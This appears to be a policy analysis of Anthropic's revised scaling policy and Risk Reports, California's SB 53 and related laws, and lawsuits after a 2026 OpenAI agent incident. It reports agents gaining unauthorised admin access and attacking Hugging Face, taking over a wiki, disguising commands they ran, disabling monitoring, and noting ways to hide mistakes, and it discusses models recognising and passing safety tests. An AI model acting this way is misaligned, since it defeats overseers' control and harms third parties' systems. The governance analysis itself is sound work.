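| Outside review of Risk Reports | No such reports | Only for a very capable model and a heavily redacted report | Also when the company's trustees request it |

Anthropic's firmest remaining promise is to keep its existing protections against chemical and biological misuse or improve on them. These include classifiers, which are programs that block dangerous requests and answers. Anthropic also thinks every frontier developer whose AI greatly speeds up research should be able to argue convincingly that even a state-backed team could not steal or misuse its models, but it does not commit to meeting that standard on its own.

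Anthropic does commit to delaying development in two cases. The first is when it has, or will soon have, a "highly capable" model and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one. The second is when every competitor with such a model has strong safeguards and Anthropic does not. If a single competitor finds a better safeguard that costs no more, Anthropic will make a serious effort to match it but won't necessarily wait. The company concedes that it will often lack the information to tell whether any of these situations has arisen.

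The new policy also created a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a public list of goals that the company grades itself on and describes as "not hard commitments". The early record is good. By 2 April Anthropic had finished an internal report on data retention and launched a set of ambitious security research projects, although launching such projects is much easier than getting results from them. In February it had also set a goal to become, by January 2027, at least as good at finding ways around its own biological and chemical weapons filters as all the participants in its bug bounty programme combined. According to Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026), the company completed this goal on 6 October, after comparing an automated system with bounties it had run between April and September. The goal was measurable, and the company had expressed only moderate confidence of reaching it,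 but Anthropic chose the goal, designed the comparison and announced the result itself.

### Redactions and the trigger for outside review

Risk Reports are the main replacement for the old promise. Version 3.4 of Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) requires one every three to six months. Each report must cover all public models, and any internal ones that Anthropic judges significantly more dangerous than those it has already analysed. It must also explain why the company thinks the benefits justify the risks. If part of that justification is that other developers' models are just as dangerous, the report must be approved by the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees oversee the company.

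Anthropic may redact material to meet legal duties, protect trade secrets, keep dangerous information from the public or preserve someone's privacy. Since July it has had to acknowledge each redaction and try to briefly explain it. The exception for trade secrets is broad, because the best evidence of how fast a company's models are improving is usually also what its competitors most want to see.

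Anthropic must arrange an outside review whenever the trust requests one, though that review may be private. Without a request, it must do so only when a report covers a "highly capable" model and is so heavily redacted that a reader of the public version could not meaningfully judge whether the conclusions are right. A model is "highly capable" if Anthropic concludes that it has crossed the threshold for automated AI research. The company's chief executive, its Responsible Scaling Officer, the board or the trust can decide that the redactions are extensive enough to meet this standard.

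The review has strong terms, but it does little good if nothing ever triggers it. Reviewers see a report with almost nothing removed, and Anthropic asks them to comment publicly within 30 days. They must have no financial interest in the company or close personal ties to its staff. They can criticise the redactions and how Anthropic treated them as reviewers, as long as they don't reveal confidential details. Transluce, by contrast, may not publish any results about OpenAI's internal models.

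The threshold is a doubling of the pace of progress. The doubling must plausibly be due in large part to AI doing research or engineering, and the trend must look likely to accelerate further. If developers normally use three times as much computing power as the year before and use it three times as efficiently, they make a ninefold gain in a year. At double the pace, they would make two years' progress in one, a gain of 9 × 9, or 81-fold. Anthropic has revised the definition of the threshold twice since February and admits that it "has proven difficult to operationalize".

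### The August 2026 Risk Report

Anthropic published its second Risk Report on 14 August. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a reading for security specialists, notes that two of the four risk ratings had gone up since February, though neither rose above "low". Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) divides its longest argument, on misalignment, into eight claims stated with different degrees of confidence.

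| Claim | Anthropic's judgement |
|---|---|
| Models have strong abilities to act covertly | Unlikely |
| Expected harm from known misalignment | Low |
| Models have severe misalignment that is pervasive but undiscovered | Very unlikely |
| Expected harm from undiscovered severe misalignment that appears only in some contexts | Low |
| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from known or context-dependent misalignment | Likely |
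| Safeguards would prevent a catastrophe from undiscovered pervasive misalignment | Somewhat likely |
| The company has considered the right threats | Sufficiently |
| Risk from misalignment that someone engineered deliberately | Low |

Anthropic thinks it only "somewhat likely" that its safeguards would prevent a catastrophe if a model were thoroughly misaligned and nobody had noticed. The low overall rating therefore depends heavily on the third claim, that no such model exists.

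That claim rests on four arguments. Anthropic's experience with earlier models and its assessment of the current ones each make hidden misalignment "unlikely". Its experience with adversarially designed training and its study of how it trained the current models each make it "somewhat unlikely". Together, the four arguments are supposed to make it "very unlikely", which is reasonable if they would not all fail for the same reason.

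Suppose the chance of hidden misalignment is 20% before any checks, and that a misaligned model would pass each check 30% of the time while a safe one would always pass. Passing one check lowers the chance of misalignment to 7%, and passing three independent checks lowers it to 0.7%. But if the same 30% of misaligned models can recognise and pass every check, the second and third add nothing, and the chance stays at 7%. Anthropic acknowledges this limitation, saying its models may recognise tests more often than it believes. It also acknowledges that the models may have stronger covert abilities than it thinks, that their abilities and tendencies may change suddenly as they grow, and that some context-dependent misalignment may be harder to find and more harmful than expected.

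Words like "very unlikely" can also cover a wide range of probabilities. If "very unlikely" means a 2% chance that a severely misaligned model exists, and "somewhat likely" means a 60% chance that the safeguards would stop it, the chance that such a model exists and the safeguards would not stop it is 0.8%. If "very unlikely" means 0.2%, that chance is 0.08%. Someone deciding whether a company should continue would want to know which figure is closer to the truth.

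The report includes a review by Claude, Anthropic's own model, of the assessment. This review may well catch careless reasoning, but it does not protect against hidden misalignment, which matters most here, because a misaligned model could approve the argument that it is aligned.

The report is valuable for the facts it discloses. It revealed an internal model, Model 2, that Anthropic has no plans to release and that would probably never have had a system card. It also revealed that the company's biological weapons classifiers had not been running on some conversations for eleven months, from May 2025 to April 2026. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* argues that this lapse was the most serious item in the report, although most of the press led with misalignment.

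The gap is a problem for both sides of the argument about commitments. It began under the old policy, when these classifiers were part of a safeguard that Anthropic said it required, so a firm promise did not ensure that they were on. The gap may not have broken the old rules, which allowed monitoring and restricted access instead of the usual filters for internal use and trusted users. But in its first Risk Report, in February, Anthropic rated the same danger without noticing that the filters were off. Neither a promise nor a report is much use if the company is wrong about its own systems. Anthropic did at least disclose the gap in its August report, and it had to lower its earlier assessment of how well it had controlled the risk.

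thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, had been sceptical of these reports and changed his mind, because Anthropic had revealed alarming things that it did not have to disclose. His approval assumes that the company is not "silently omitting the worst of it". A reader of the public version can't check that.

### An estimate of 1.97

The redactions in the section on automated research hid how close Anthropic thought AI was to doubling its rate of progress. In the public version, Anthropic wrote that AI was speeding up its progress significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) compares this with the private version, where the central estimate was just under two. Anthropic thought this estimate was more likely to be too high than too low, but added that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall". METR read the private version and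 calculated that one of its indicators implied a factor of 1.97.

Nobody can measure AI progress precisely enough to tell 1.97 from 2. "Roughly two" would have been more informative, as METR suggested, and would have given readers a quite different impression of how near the threshold was. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low but finds it plausible that they had already crossed the threshold. Most of the researchers involved, at METR and Anthropic, leaned towards thinking the models had not.

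If Anthropic had declared the threshold crossed in August and the redactions were significant, it would have had to give the public an outside review of the entire report, including the argument about misalignment. The trustees could have requested a review anyway, but thezvi notes that they had not. METR's review covered one section and appeared in November, as part of a wider investigation that Anthropic had agreed to.

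Even that investigation was published only in part. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) states that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, giving as its reason that the information could speed up other developers. This is a serious safety reason if faster progress is itself the danger, but a company would also want to keep the same information secret for commercial reasons. METR was free to publish its main conclusions about risk and to list the important kinds of evidence it could not discuss, so readers at least know that the gaps are large.

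*Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026) traces what happened next through successive drafts of Anthropic's prospectus, the document it must give investors before selling shares to the public. On 26 October the company warned that it might not notice a significant acceleration until afterwards. A week later it admitted that this had happened before, and wrote that it "may imminently meet" the threshold. On 6 November *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) argued from METR's published findings that Anthropic had already met it. Cotra works at METR but was not part of the investigation and had not seen the unredacted report. On 10 November Anthropic told investors that it had met the threshold, judging by its overall rate of progress and what it expected of future models.

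Zinner found no separate announcement on Anthropic's news or policy pages. The most important decision so far under a policy built around public reporting first appeared in a financial document, without the forecasts behind it. Anthropic wrote that it was still "evaluating the implications" and would publish more.

There is also a loophole in the rule on outside review. Anthropic decided that the company as a whole had met the threshold, but according to the system card for Claude Mythos 5.2, published the day before, that model probably has not. The rule applies to reports covering a model that has crossed the threshold. On a literal reading, Anthropic could have met the threshold without having any "highly capable" model, in which case it would not need an outside review unless the trustees requested one. The same definition applies to its promise to delay development if it is clearly in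 the lead. I doubt that Anthropic intended this, and the next Risk Report, due by mid-February 2027, will show how the company interprets the rule. In that report, Anthropic must also discuss whether it meets the security standard it recommends to everyone at this threshold.

### The argument from collective action

Anthropic's main defence of the change is that the danger to the public depends on every frontier developer, not just one. It argues that if a careful company stops while others carry on, the least careful ones set the pace, and the careful one loses its influence and its ability to do safety research on the best models. Williams and Freund report that Holden Karnofsky, who led the rewrite, also thinks that sufficient regulation is unlikely and that the highest level of security against state hackers isn't currently possible.

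Whether this holds depends on how much a careful developer reduces the danger from the others. Suppose a careful developer has a 0.5% chance each year of causing a catastrophe, and two less careful ones have a 1% chance each. The chance that at least one of the three causes a catastrophe in a given year is about 2.5%. If the careful developer stops and nothing else changes, this falls to about 2%. But if the risk from each of the others rises above about 1.25%, because they take over its customers and nobody shows them better safeguards, the pause increases the total risk.

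Some evidence suggests that Anthropic influences the other companies. Eleven companies adopted safety frameworks after Anthropic published the first. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) writes that when new recruits say they chose Anthropic for a particular safety practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and that those companies usually become interested in the practice. As Anthropic's chief executive, he has an interest in believing this. This evidence doesn't show that the influence is large enough, or that a pause of a few months would destroy it.

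The argument also does not fully justify the change. The old policy already allowed Anthropic to continue if its rivals did, so its commitments never required it to fall behind. Anthropic used to start with strict safeguards and need a reason to relax them, whereas it now starts with weaker ones and must do more only if it has evidence about its competitors. Because it expects that evidence to be poor, the weaker safeguards will often stay in place.

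Karnofsky's side replies that companies rarely get clear proof that a model is dangerous. They are more likely to spend a long time unable to show whether the risk is low or high, and a company that stopped on such evidence might seem to be raising a false alarm. I find this persuasive as an objection to an automatic pause, but less so as a reason to remove the duty to say openly that an exception is being made. Under the old policy, using the escape clause would itself have been a warning to governments and the public.

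### The incentive not to declare a threshold

The other argument for the change is that the old policy discouraged honesty. Admitting that a model had crossed a high threshold could force Anthropic into extremely expensive security work or a pause, which gave the company a strong reason to decide that no model had crossed it. In Polinsky and Shavell's analysis, firms avoid tests because they would have to publish bad results. In both cases, a rule meant to protect the public discourages companies from finding out the truth.

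Anthropic's February 2026 decision on Claude Opus 4.6 fits this account. The company found that the model fell short of a threshold, but admitted that this was getting hard to determine. Nine months later, after Anthropic had dropped its commitment to pause, it did what the reformers had predicted and declared a threshold met based on a forecast, without waiting for proof.

But other explanations are possible. A company that misleads investors in a prospectus can face lawsuits, so Anthropic's lawyers may have wanted the warning included regardless of what the safety policy required. METR had also just published its doubts. In August, when the consequences of crossing the threshold were already much milder, the public version of the Risk Report still made the threshold look further away than the private version did. Removing the pause probably made candour easier, but it did not make Anthropic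 eager to volunteer bad news.

Williams and Freund accept the argument with some reluctance. They say Anthropic could have kept the promise and paused, kept it and used the escape clause, or dropped it and explained why. They prefer the last, because using the escape clause would tempt the company to argue that its own contribution to the risk was small. They also object that Anthropic now sets its goals, judges its progress and chooses its redactions, which they compare to grading its own homework. An independent body checks about once a year whether Anthropic followed its procedures, but not whether its judgements about safety were right. They suggest firmer promises that would put little burden on the company, such as a minimum budget for safety goals or board approval before releasing models above a certain capability. Neither depends on what competitors do, so the collective action argument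 does not apply to them.

### Pressure to stop

Some worried that dropping its commitment to pause would make it easier for Anthropic to release a model whose risks it considered unacceptable. Williams and Freund point out that breaking the commitment would have brought public scrutiny and perhaps government action, while disclosing high risk on an inner page of a Risk Report would not. They were less worried than others because they had never thought a pause likely.

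On 30 November 2026, Anthropic suspended the general release of new advanced models so that safety and security work could keep up, as Eadicicco (2026) reports in *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. The company had declared the threshold met less than three weeks earlier, but nothing in its new policy required a pause. Critics of the policy had reason to expect that Anthropic would not pause voluntarily.

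This is good evidence that Anthropic was still willing to give up revenue for safety, but weaker evidence that published reports can replace a commitment. A company that stops voluntarily can start again whenever it likes, and outsiders have no agreed standard for objecting. Holding back a general release also does not by itself stop a company from training models or using them internally, which is where the danger from automated research arises. Anthropic's spokesperson had made the same point about keeping models internal earlier in the year.

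In his essay, Amodei still calls a halt to AI development infeasible and undesirable, but adds that if Anthropic came to believe that AI could not be built safely, "we would stop". This is close to the old promice without the thresholds. He also proposes legislation on risk assessments, audits, embedded evaluators and limits on how fast AI improves itself. These proposals largely answer one of Williams and Freund's objections, that a company which blames collective action should campaign harder for rules that bind everyone.

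### Imitation by rivals

Williams and Freund also feared that other companies would copy the weaker promises without copying the reports. The effect of this would depend on how strong the other companies' promises were. In December 2025 SaferAI, a nonprofit that rates AI companies' risk management, scored twelve safety frameworks on 65 criteria drawn from safety-critical industries. The criteria covered how companies identify, analyse and treat risks, and how they govern the whole process. Scores ranged from 8% to 35%, and a company that combined the best existing practices from all twelve would have reached only 52%. The most common gaps included the lack of numerical limits on risk and of clear capability levels at which a company would pause, so most rivals had few commitments of this kind to abandon.

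The scores measure what companies wrote down, not what they did. Anthropic's missing classifier, for example, would not have lowered its score, and a company can raise its score by adding promises it may never keep.

OpenAI's Preparedness Framework is the most useful comparison because it still has the older form, in which specific capabilities require specific safeguards before release and, at the highest capability level, during development. However, the April 2025 version allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must say so publicly and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase the overall risk.

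OpenAI answered the criticism over GPT-5.3-Codex without relying on that clause. It interpreted its own rules as not covering the model, and nobody outside the company had the authority to overrule it. When a company interprets its own promise, the promise can fail without anyone openly breaking it. Anthropic's old policy had the same weakness.

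## What the law requires companies to disclose, and to whom

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, usually called SB 53, requires a large developer to comply with the safety framework it publishes. The state's attorney general can sue if it doesn't, so at least one outsider can now object when a company reads its own safety rules too generously. But the company still decides what the framework promises, and it can change those promises as long as it publishes the new version and its reasons within 30 days.

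### Three regimes

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 53 in September 2025. New York's governor, Kathy Hochul, signed the RAISE Act that December, after agreeing on changes that brought it closer to California's law. The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI is voluntary, but companies that sign it can use it to show that they comply with the binding AI Act.

| | California: SB 53 | New York: RAISE Act | EU: Code of Practice |
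|---|---|---|---|
| Who is covered | Developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations; most duties apply only above $500 million in yearly revenue | Large frontier developers, defined much as in California | Signatories whose models pose "systemic risk", presumed above 10²⁵ operations |
| The public sees | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Safety framework; a report with each new model | Summaries of the framework and model reports, where needed to assess or reduce risk |
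| Only an authority sees | Incident reports; summaries of risk from internal use | Incident reports, sent to a new state office | Full framework, full model reports, incident reports |
| Incident deadlines | 15 days; 24 hours if death or serious injury is imminent | 72 hours | 2 to 15 days depending on the harm; 5 for a serious cybersecurity breach |
| Permitted redactions | Trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety, national security, compliance with other laws | Similar grounds | Public summaries may omit commercial secrets and details that would weaken safeguards |
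| Maximum penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million for later violations | None in the Code; under the AI Act, 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| Whistleblowers | Protects staff who work on the risk of critical incidents | No protection of its own; general labour law applies | Signatories promise not to retaliate |
| In effect | January 2026 | January 2027 | August 2025; fines from August 2026 |

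California can fine a developer with $20 billion in yearly revenue at most $1 million for a single violation, or 0.005% of that revenue. Under the AI Act, the fine could reach $600 million. A serious outside audit could cost more than the Californian fine, so bad publicity and possible lawsuits probably deter companies more than that fine does.

California requires companies to disclose more to the public than Europe does, but less to officials. A signatory to the European Code sends its full model report to the EU's AI Office. In California, a company publishes a redacted version, describes what kind of material it removed and why, and keeps the removed material for five years. It has to show that material only if an investigator or a court demands it.

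### What SB 53 makes public and what it keeps confidential

Large developers already published most of what California now requires. Under the California Legislature's *SB-53 Artificial intelligence models* (2025), an ordinary system card is enough for a new model if it summarises the company's assessments of catastrophic risk, their results, and how far outside evaluators took part. The main change is that companies must publish this report before or when they release the model. If the law had applied in the spring of 2025, Google probably could not have launched Gemini 2.5 Pro with only a promise to publish a card.

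A model used only inside the company doesn't trigger this report. Instead, a large developer sends the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment it has made of catastrophic risk from internal use, every three months or on another reasonable schedule it sets. Only officials with a specific need to know may read the summaries, and the public can't obtain them through a records request. So if OpenAI filed one in the spring of 2026, the public can't check whether it mentioned agents using an improvised message board. The law lets officials share incident reports and employees' complaints with legislators, the governor and the federal government, but it doesn't mention sharing these summaries.

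SB 53 also bans companies from making any "materially false or misleading statement" about catastrophic risk from their frontier models or how they manage it. A catastrophic risk is a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to killing or seriously injuring more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in property damage, in one incident. The incident must involve the model helping with weapons of mass destruction, carrying out a cyberattack or serious crime without human supervision, or evading control. Large developers also may not mislead people about whether they follow their own frameworks. The ban does not cover statements that a company made in good faith and that were reasonable at the time.

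The ban isn't limited to official filings, so it could reach a blog post or an interview. It doesn't force a company to speak, so a developer may keep quiet about an embarrassing test. But the developer may not describe its monitoring as complete when it knows that some of its most dangerous experiments are unmonitored. Borderline wording will be much harder to judge. A critic could say that Anthropic's public wording of August 2026 was misleading because it hid how close the company thought AI was to doubling its pace of progress. Anthropic could answer that the wording was true, that the company believed it, and that the law permits redactions.

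From January 2027, the Office of Emergency Services must also write a yearly report on the incidents it has reviewed. The report goes to the Legislature and the governor, with the information combined and the companies' names removed, according to AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). It covers only incidents that meet the law's definition, so the first edition could leave out the best-known AI incidents of 2026. Readers might then mistake a short list for evidence of a safe year.

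### Misbehaviour that fits no category

California officials said that the July attack on Hugging Face did not meet SB 53's reporting threshold (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). The law recognises four kinds of critical safety incident. Two, unauthorised access to a model's weights and loss of control over a model, count only if someone is hurt or killed. A third is harm from a catastrophic risk that has materialised. Nobody died in the attack, and nobody has reported damage close to $1 billion.

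The remaining kind of incident does not require anyone to be harmed. It covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, and it comes closest to what happened, since METR found that some agents had learned to display one command while running another. But the deception must occur outside a test designed to provoke it, and must show a "materially increased catastrophic risk". OpenAI's test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the first condition might not have ruled the case out. The second requires someone to judge how much such a minor deception raises the chance of mass death, and the developer makes that judgment first because it files the report.

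According to The Next Web, the European deadlines start when a company becomes aware of an incident. By 6 July OpenAI knew that agents had gained administrator access to one of its internal services. If that counted as a serious cybersecurity breach, the five-day reporting deadline expired on 11 July, the day the agents began their attack. A report filed on time would still have gone to the AI Office and national authorities, not to Hugging Face.

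The wiki that OpenAI's agents took over is a harder case for both regimes, because it involved no obvious break-in and no serious harm. Similarly, a model that writes itself notes about hiding mistakes may be an important warning to other developers but has not yet hurt anybody. Companies can withhold such findings from the authorities without missing a reporting deadline, although regulators could learn from these near misses with the least harm.

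The disclosure process OpenAI announced in September fills part of this gap, but OpenAI calls it voluntary and can therefore narrow it at any time. In August, OpenAI also urged California to strengthen SB 53, a law it had earlier opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). Like OpenAI's proposal for industry-wide limits, the request may be sincere and still serve the company's interests. Jacob Steinhardt of Transluce wants AI held to the standards that apply to other high-risk scientific research.

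Scott Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, thinks Governor Newsom should have signed his earlier bill, SB 1047, instead of vetoing it in 2024. SB 1047's definition of an incident fit what happened in 2026 much better than SB 53's does. It covered events that demonstrably raised the risk of severe harm, including a model acting on its own without a user's request and a critical failure of a company's controls, so the attack on Hugging Face would plausibly have qualified.

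A broad definition, however, could overwhelm the people who read the reports. OpenAI has told California of more than 80 losses of control during testing, and a lawsuit against five developers cites press reports of thousands of events under investigation across the industry. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a Carnegie Endowment report whose lead writer is Scott Singer, lists sorting through incident information among the early choices on which SB 53's success depends. One workable rule would require a prompt report whenever a model gets past a restriction and reaches somebody else's system, and a quarterly count of all smaller incidents. That rule would have covered both the Hugging Face and wiki incidents without requiring a separate filing for every minor one.

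SB 53's review process won't fix the definition of "critical safety incident", because it covers only three other terms. Each year the state's Department of Technology must recommend whether to update the definitions of "frontier model", "frontier developer" and "large frontier developer".

### Employees who report what the company does not

Employees can sometimes give the authorities information that the company does not have to disclose. SB 53 forbids developers to punish a "covered employee" for telling the attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company about a specific and substantial danger from a catastrophic risk, or about a violation of the law. If the employee shows that the report contributed to a dismissal, the company must prove by clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed the person anyway. Large developers must also run an anonymous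 internal reporting channel, update the person who made the report every month, and share reports with directors every quarter.

The weakness of SB 53's whistleblower protections is that they cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. Winshell (2025), in *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections*, reports that late amendments narrowed eligibility and weakened safeguards that critics had wanted. An engineer who maintains an internal software service and notices agents misusing it might not qualify, even though warnings surfaced at OpenAI in roughly this way. General California law still protects such an engineer for reporting a violation, but it is less clearly useful when the danger is real and the company has broken no rule, as was apparently the case with much of the misbehaviour before July. SB 53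 does not protect disclosures to the press.

### From investigation to lawsuit

California Attorney General Rob Bonta served a subpoena on OpenAI at the end of September as part of an investigation into the Hugging Face attack, according to his office's announcement, *As Part of Ongoing Investigation, Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena* (2026). California sued the company on 16 November. Bonta wants a judge to order OpenAI to change its practices and give up profits from the risky ones, according to Boone's *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (2026).

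The first page of the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* cites the state's laws on unfair competition and public nuisance, not SB 53. That choice makes sense because the state had already said that the attack was not reportable under SB 53. That law's penalties for developers are fines, whereas the older laws let a court order a company to act differently. Still, California's biggest case against a frontier developer rests on statutes written long before AI agents existed, which is awkward for SB 53 as a transparency law.

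The figure of more than 80 losses of control comes from this complaint; OpenAI had published six cases in September. The two figures may cover different kinds of events, since the state could be using "loss of control" to describe much milder ones, but the larger figure came from an official investigation, not the company's publications. The complaint also alleges that OpenAI answered the subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages, and refused to describe the full range of incidents it knew about.

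These are allegations, and at least one conflicts with OpenAI's published account. According to the complaint, OpenAI claims it learned of its loss of control only when Hugging Face informed it. According to OpenAI's August chronology, its own monitoring raised the alert first. OpenAI's spokesperson responded that the suit singles out one company for a problem every major AI lab has identified, and pointed to the technical and independent reports published since the attack.

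The federal government has relied more on pressure than on law. Duball wrote in early October, in *OpenAI faces California DOJ subpoena amid growing cybersecurity incident notices*, that the Federal Trade Commission was reportedly about to escalate a probe of OpenAI and other developers. Meanwhile, companies were starting to adopt a self-regulatory safety framework that President Trump had set out.

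Federal officials and lawmakers have also tried to stop states from regulating AI. Congress rejected one proposed ban on state rules, and 36 state attorneys general opposed another in a defence bill, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta Opposes FCC’s Inquiry into State AI Preemption*. SB 53 does not apply where federal law overrides it. It also lets companies report under a federal scheme instead if California finds that scheme at least as strict. A federal law that overrode state rules without matching their requirements would leave the public with less information than it has now.

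Companies can also challenge disclosure laws in court. Elon Musk's company xAI sued over a separate California law that requires summaries of training data, arguing that the law unconstitutionally takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak. Sokhansanj, writing for the Institute for Law & AI, notes that other developers could use the same arguments against later transparency rules. In March 2026 a federal judge refused to suspend the law during the case because xAI had relied on "generalizations and hypotheticals", as Bloomberg Law's *X.AI Fails to Block California AI Training-Transparency Law* (2026) reports. The ruling helps defenders of SB 53 a little, but it was preliminary, and a company might object more strongly to publishing its judgement of catastrophic risk than to describing a dataset.

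### Published research as evidence in court

Most of the liability a developer faces comes from older, more general law. In a negligence case, the injured person must show that the company failed to take reasonable care and that this failure caused the harm. American judges sometimes compare the cost of a precaution with the probability of the harm multiplied by its size.

Suppose a monitor costs $1 million and would prevent an accident costing $100 million. If the developer reasonably estimates the chance of that accident at 0.1%, the expected loss is $100,000, and it can defend its decision not to buy the monitor. If it then runs a test and raises its estimate to 5%, the expected loss is $5 million, and it can no longer defend that decision. Reasonable care requires more of the developer because it now knows more about the risk, even though the model hasn't changed.

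Publication makes this knowledge easy to prove. Bonta's suit cites OpenAI's October report that agents used inside the company could disable monitoring and suppress its alerts. It also cites a research report from a month later, which found that more capable models are harder to supervise. Without these publications, the state would have had to get the same facts through subpoenas, which it says OpenAI resisted.

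A second suit relies even more on this method. In November 2026, the advocacy group Public Citizen and three other organisations sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX. The Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) quotes the companies' leaders at length, including Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that the future of AI goes "really, really badly". It also cites Anthropic's warning to investors that the whole insurance industry might be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

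Such statements prove general worry, but they are weaker evidence than test results. A staff report that agents had used a test environment's route to the internet would show that the company knew about the route, while an executive's guess about the future of civilisation would not. The careful, specific research that is most useful to other developers is therefore also the most useful to a plaintiff.

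Research can also help a plaintiff who claims that a product was defectively designed. The plaintiff usually has to identify what was wrong with the product, and often a better way to build it. The National Law Review notes that AI developers may argue that this requirement doesn't fit a language model, because nobody can trace a particular answer to specific code. But Anthropic's account of its model guessing credentials described both a cause and a fix.

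Disclosure can also help the company. A manufacturer generally has a duty to warn users about dangers it knows or should know about. A clear notice about a coding agent's faults lets users protect themselves and weakens a later claim that they weren't told. A message in the product is a much better warning than a sentence on page 150 of a system card. But no warning to OpenAI's customers would have protected Hugging Face, which did not choose to run the agents.

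Not publishing also carries legal risk. If internal messages later show that staff knew of a hazard, a jury may see the failure to publish as concealment. That can turn a claim of carelessness into one of deceit and lead to higher damages. The Florida Attorney General, in a suit against OpenAI and Sam Altman over harm to children, alleges that they ignored warnings from inside and outside the company. Bonta argues that the true extent of OpenAI's violations is unknown because of its alleged lack of transparency.

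### The incentive not to test or write things down

A cautious lawyer may think a company is safest when it has no findings to publish or hide. The company can skip a test so that no result can appear in court, or have staff discuss a strange result by phone so that there is no message to produce. It can also route its research through its lawyers and claim that the results are confidential legal advice. Polinsky and Shavell found the same problem with compulsory disclosure, except that the expected cost there was lost sales instead of a court judgment. Fear of a judgment may be worse for safety, because engineers who avoid writing things down also stop informing each other, and poor internal communication had already contributed to OpenAI's July failure.

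Courts already hold companies responsible for what they should have known, so a developer that skips a test its competitors routinely run can't use its ignorance as a defense. This works well for familiar hazards, such as models helping with hacking, but badly for new ones, because no standard practice exists until somebody has found the hazard and published the finding.

A duty to test would go further, and SB 53 comes close to imposing one. It requires large developers to describe how they assess catastrophic risk, including risk from internal use, and to follow that description. But each developer chooses its own tests and thresholds, so it has a legal incentive to promise only what it is sure to do. A regulator could set a minimum list of tests, but the list might soon be out of date.

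Another remedy is to limit how opponents can use a company's safety work in court. American courts generally do not accept a repair made after an accident as proof that the company was negligent before it, because companies might otherwise leave the fault in place. That rule covers the repair but not necessarily the research into why it was needed. Lawmakers could extend similar protection to incident reports that companies file promptly, much as aviation regulators waive penalties for pilots who report their own mistakes. SB 53 doesn't do this. It exempts reports from public records requests but preserves existing rights and remedies, so a plaintiff may still seek the company's own copy.

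Keeping every hazard report out of court would be a mistake, because a company could report a hazard and do nothing about it, and the report could not be used against it when somebody was hurt. It seems better to protect only the reports of developers that disclose a hazard quickly and act on it. A person harmed could still sue and prove the case with other evidence, though some victims would lose the document that best supports their claim.

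### The case for transparency with verification, and the case that it is too weak

SB 53 grew out of the California Report on Frontier AI Policy, which Newsom commissioned after vetoing SB 1047. Fei-Fei Li, Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar and Jennifer Tour Chayes led the report, which was finished in June 2025 and recommended public disclosure, outside assessment, incident reporting, and protection for whistleblowers and independent researchers. Senator Scott Wiener's *Senator Wiener Expands AI Bill Into Landmark Transparency Measure* describes SB 53 as building on the report's "trust, but verify" approach.

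*Trust but Verify* gives the fullest defence of this approach. A detailed rule written too early may lock in the wrong safeguards, while waiting for proof may leave the public exposed to serious harm. Companies have most of the expertise, so the state lets them design their own safeguards and requires them to disclose the evidence. Public bodies then check the companies' claims, and legislators use what they learn to write better rules. Three contributors have since joined organisations with a direct interest: the state office that receives incident reports, Anthropic and OpenAI. Their moves are a reason for some caution, but also a sign of how few people know this field.

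The events of 2026 support part of the argument, since a technical standard drafted in 2025 would probably not have included a rule about agents sharing answers on an abandoned German wiki. But SB 53 relies much more on trusting developers than on verifying what they report. A developer must report how far outside evaluators took part, and it can comply by reporting that none did. The Office of Emergency Services reviews the incident reports it receives, but the law doesn't give it a right to inspect a company's systems or question its engineers. *Trust but Verify* itself concludes that California needs stronger arrangements for evaluation, fuller incident reports, and a way to address AI that automates its own development.

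Critics think SB 53's weakness was deliberate. Winshell (2025), in *California’s AI Safety Law Beats New York’s to Finish Line*, reports that lawmakers traded away safety and liability provisions after the technology industry lobbied them. They argue that a law requiring companies to describe their precautions, but not to take adequate ones, mainly protects the companies. Because SB 53 sets no level of danger at which a company must stop, a developer could publish an honest framework with very high thresholds, follow it exactly, report on time and still run an unacceptable risk.

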